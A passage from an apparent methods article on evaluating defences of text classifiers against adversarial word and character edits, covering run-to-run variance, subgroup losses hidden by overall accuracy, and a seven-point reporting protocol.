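McNemar's test also compares two particular trained models, and another training run might give a different result. Over five runs, the clean accuracy of the models trained against Charmer varied by about 1.3 points either way, which is more than many of the differences between defences on clean text.

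### Losses that an average hides

Hummel and colleagues' filter was 98.75% accurate, but it missed 5 of the 71 spam messages in the test set, or 7%. It wrongly blocked only 2 of the 487 legitimate ones. If a defence raised the number of missed spam messages to 12, overall accuracy would fall by 1.3 points, while the share of spam getting through would rise to 17%.

The same can happen to a group of users. Suppose 2% of clean texts are in a dialect, and a defence cuts accuracy on them from 90% to 60%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 points, and a small improvement on the other 98% would hide the loss. Spelling correctors and RobEn may well cause this kind of harm because they replace words outside their vocabulary.

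Separate figures for each class and dialect reveal such losses, but only if the test set includes enough examples of each. With 71 spam messages, the margin of error on the share caught is about 6 percentage points. Testers may have to collect extra texts from small groups, then weight each group's results by how common the group is when calculating overall accuracy.

### A short reporting protocol

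A paper that claims a defence keeps both kinds of accuracy should report:

1. **The attacker.** List the permitted edits, the source of replacement words, the outputs the attacker sees and the query limit. Keep the attacker's synonym list separate from the defender's.
2. **The baselines.** Train an undefended model with the same design, data and tuning, and test it under the same attacks. Give the accuracy of the best available undefended model as well.
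3. **Clean accuracy.** Use the whole test set with the complete defence switched on, including any rewriting or rejection of queries. Report $b$ and $c$, and give results by class and dialect.
4. **Accuracy under attack.** Include word edits, character edits and an attack designed for the defence. Count the texts that survive all of them, as a share of all texts tested.
5. **Search effort.** Show accuracy at several query budgets, and say what happened when the attacker had more freedom or more access.
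6. **Valid labels.** Have people label a sample of the successful rewordings without seeing the originals.
7. **Variation.** Train each model several times and give the average and spread, with margins of error for the test set.
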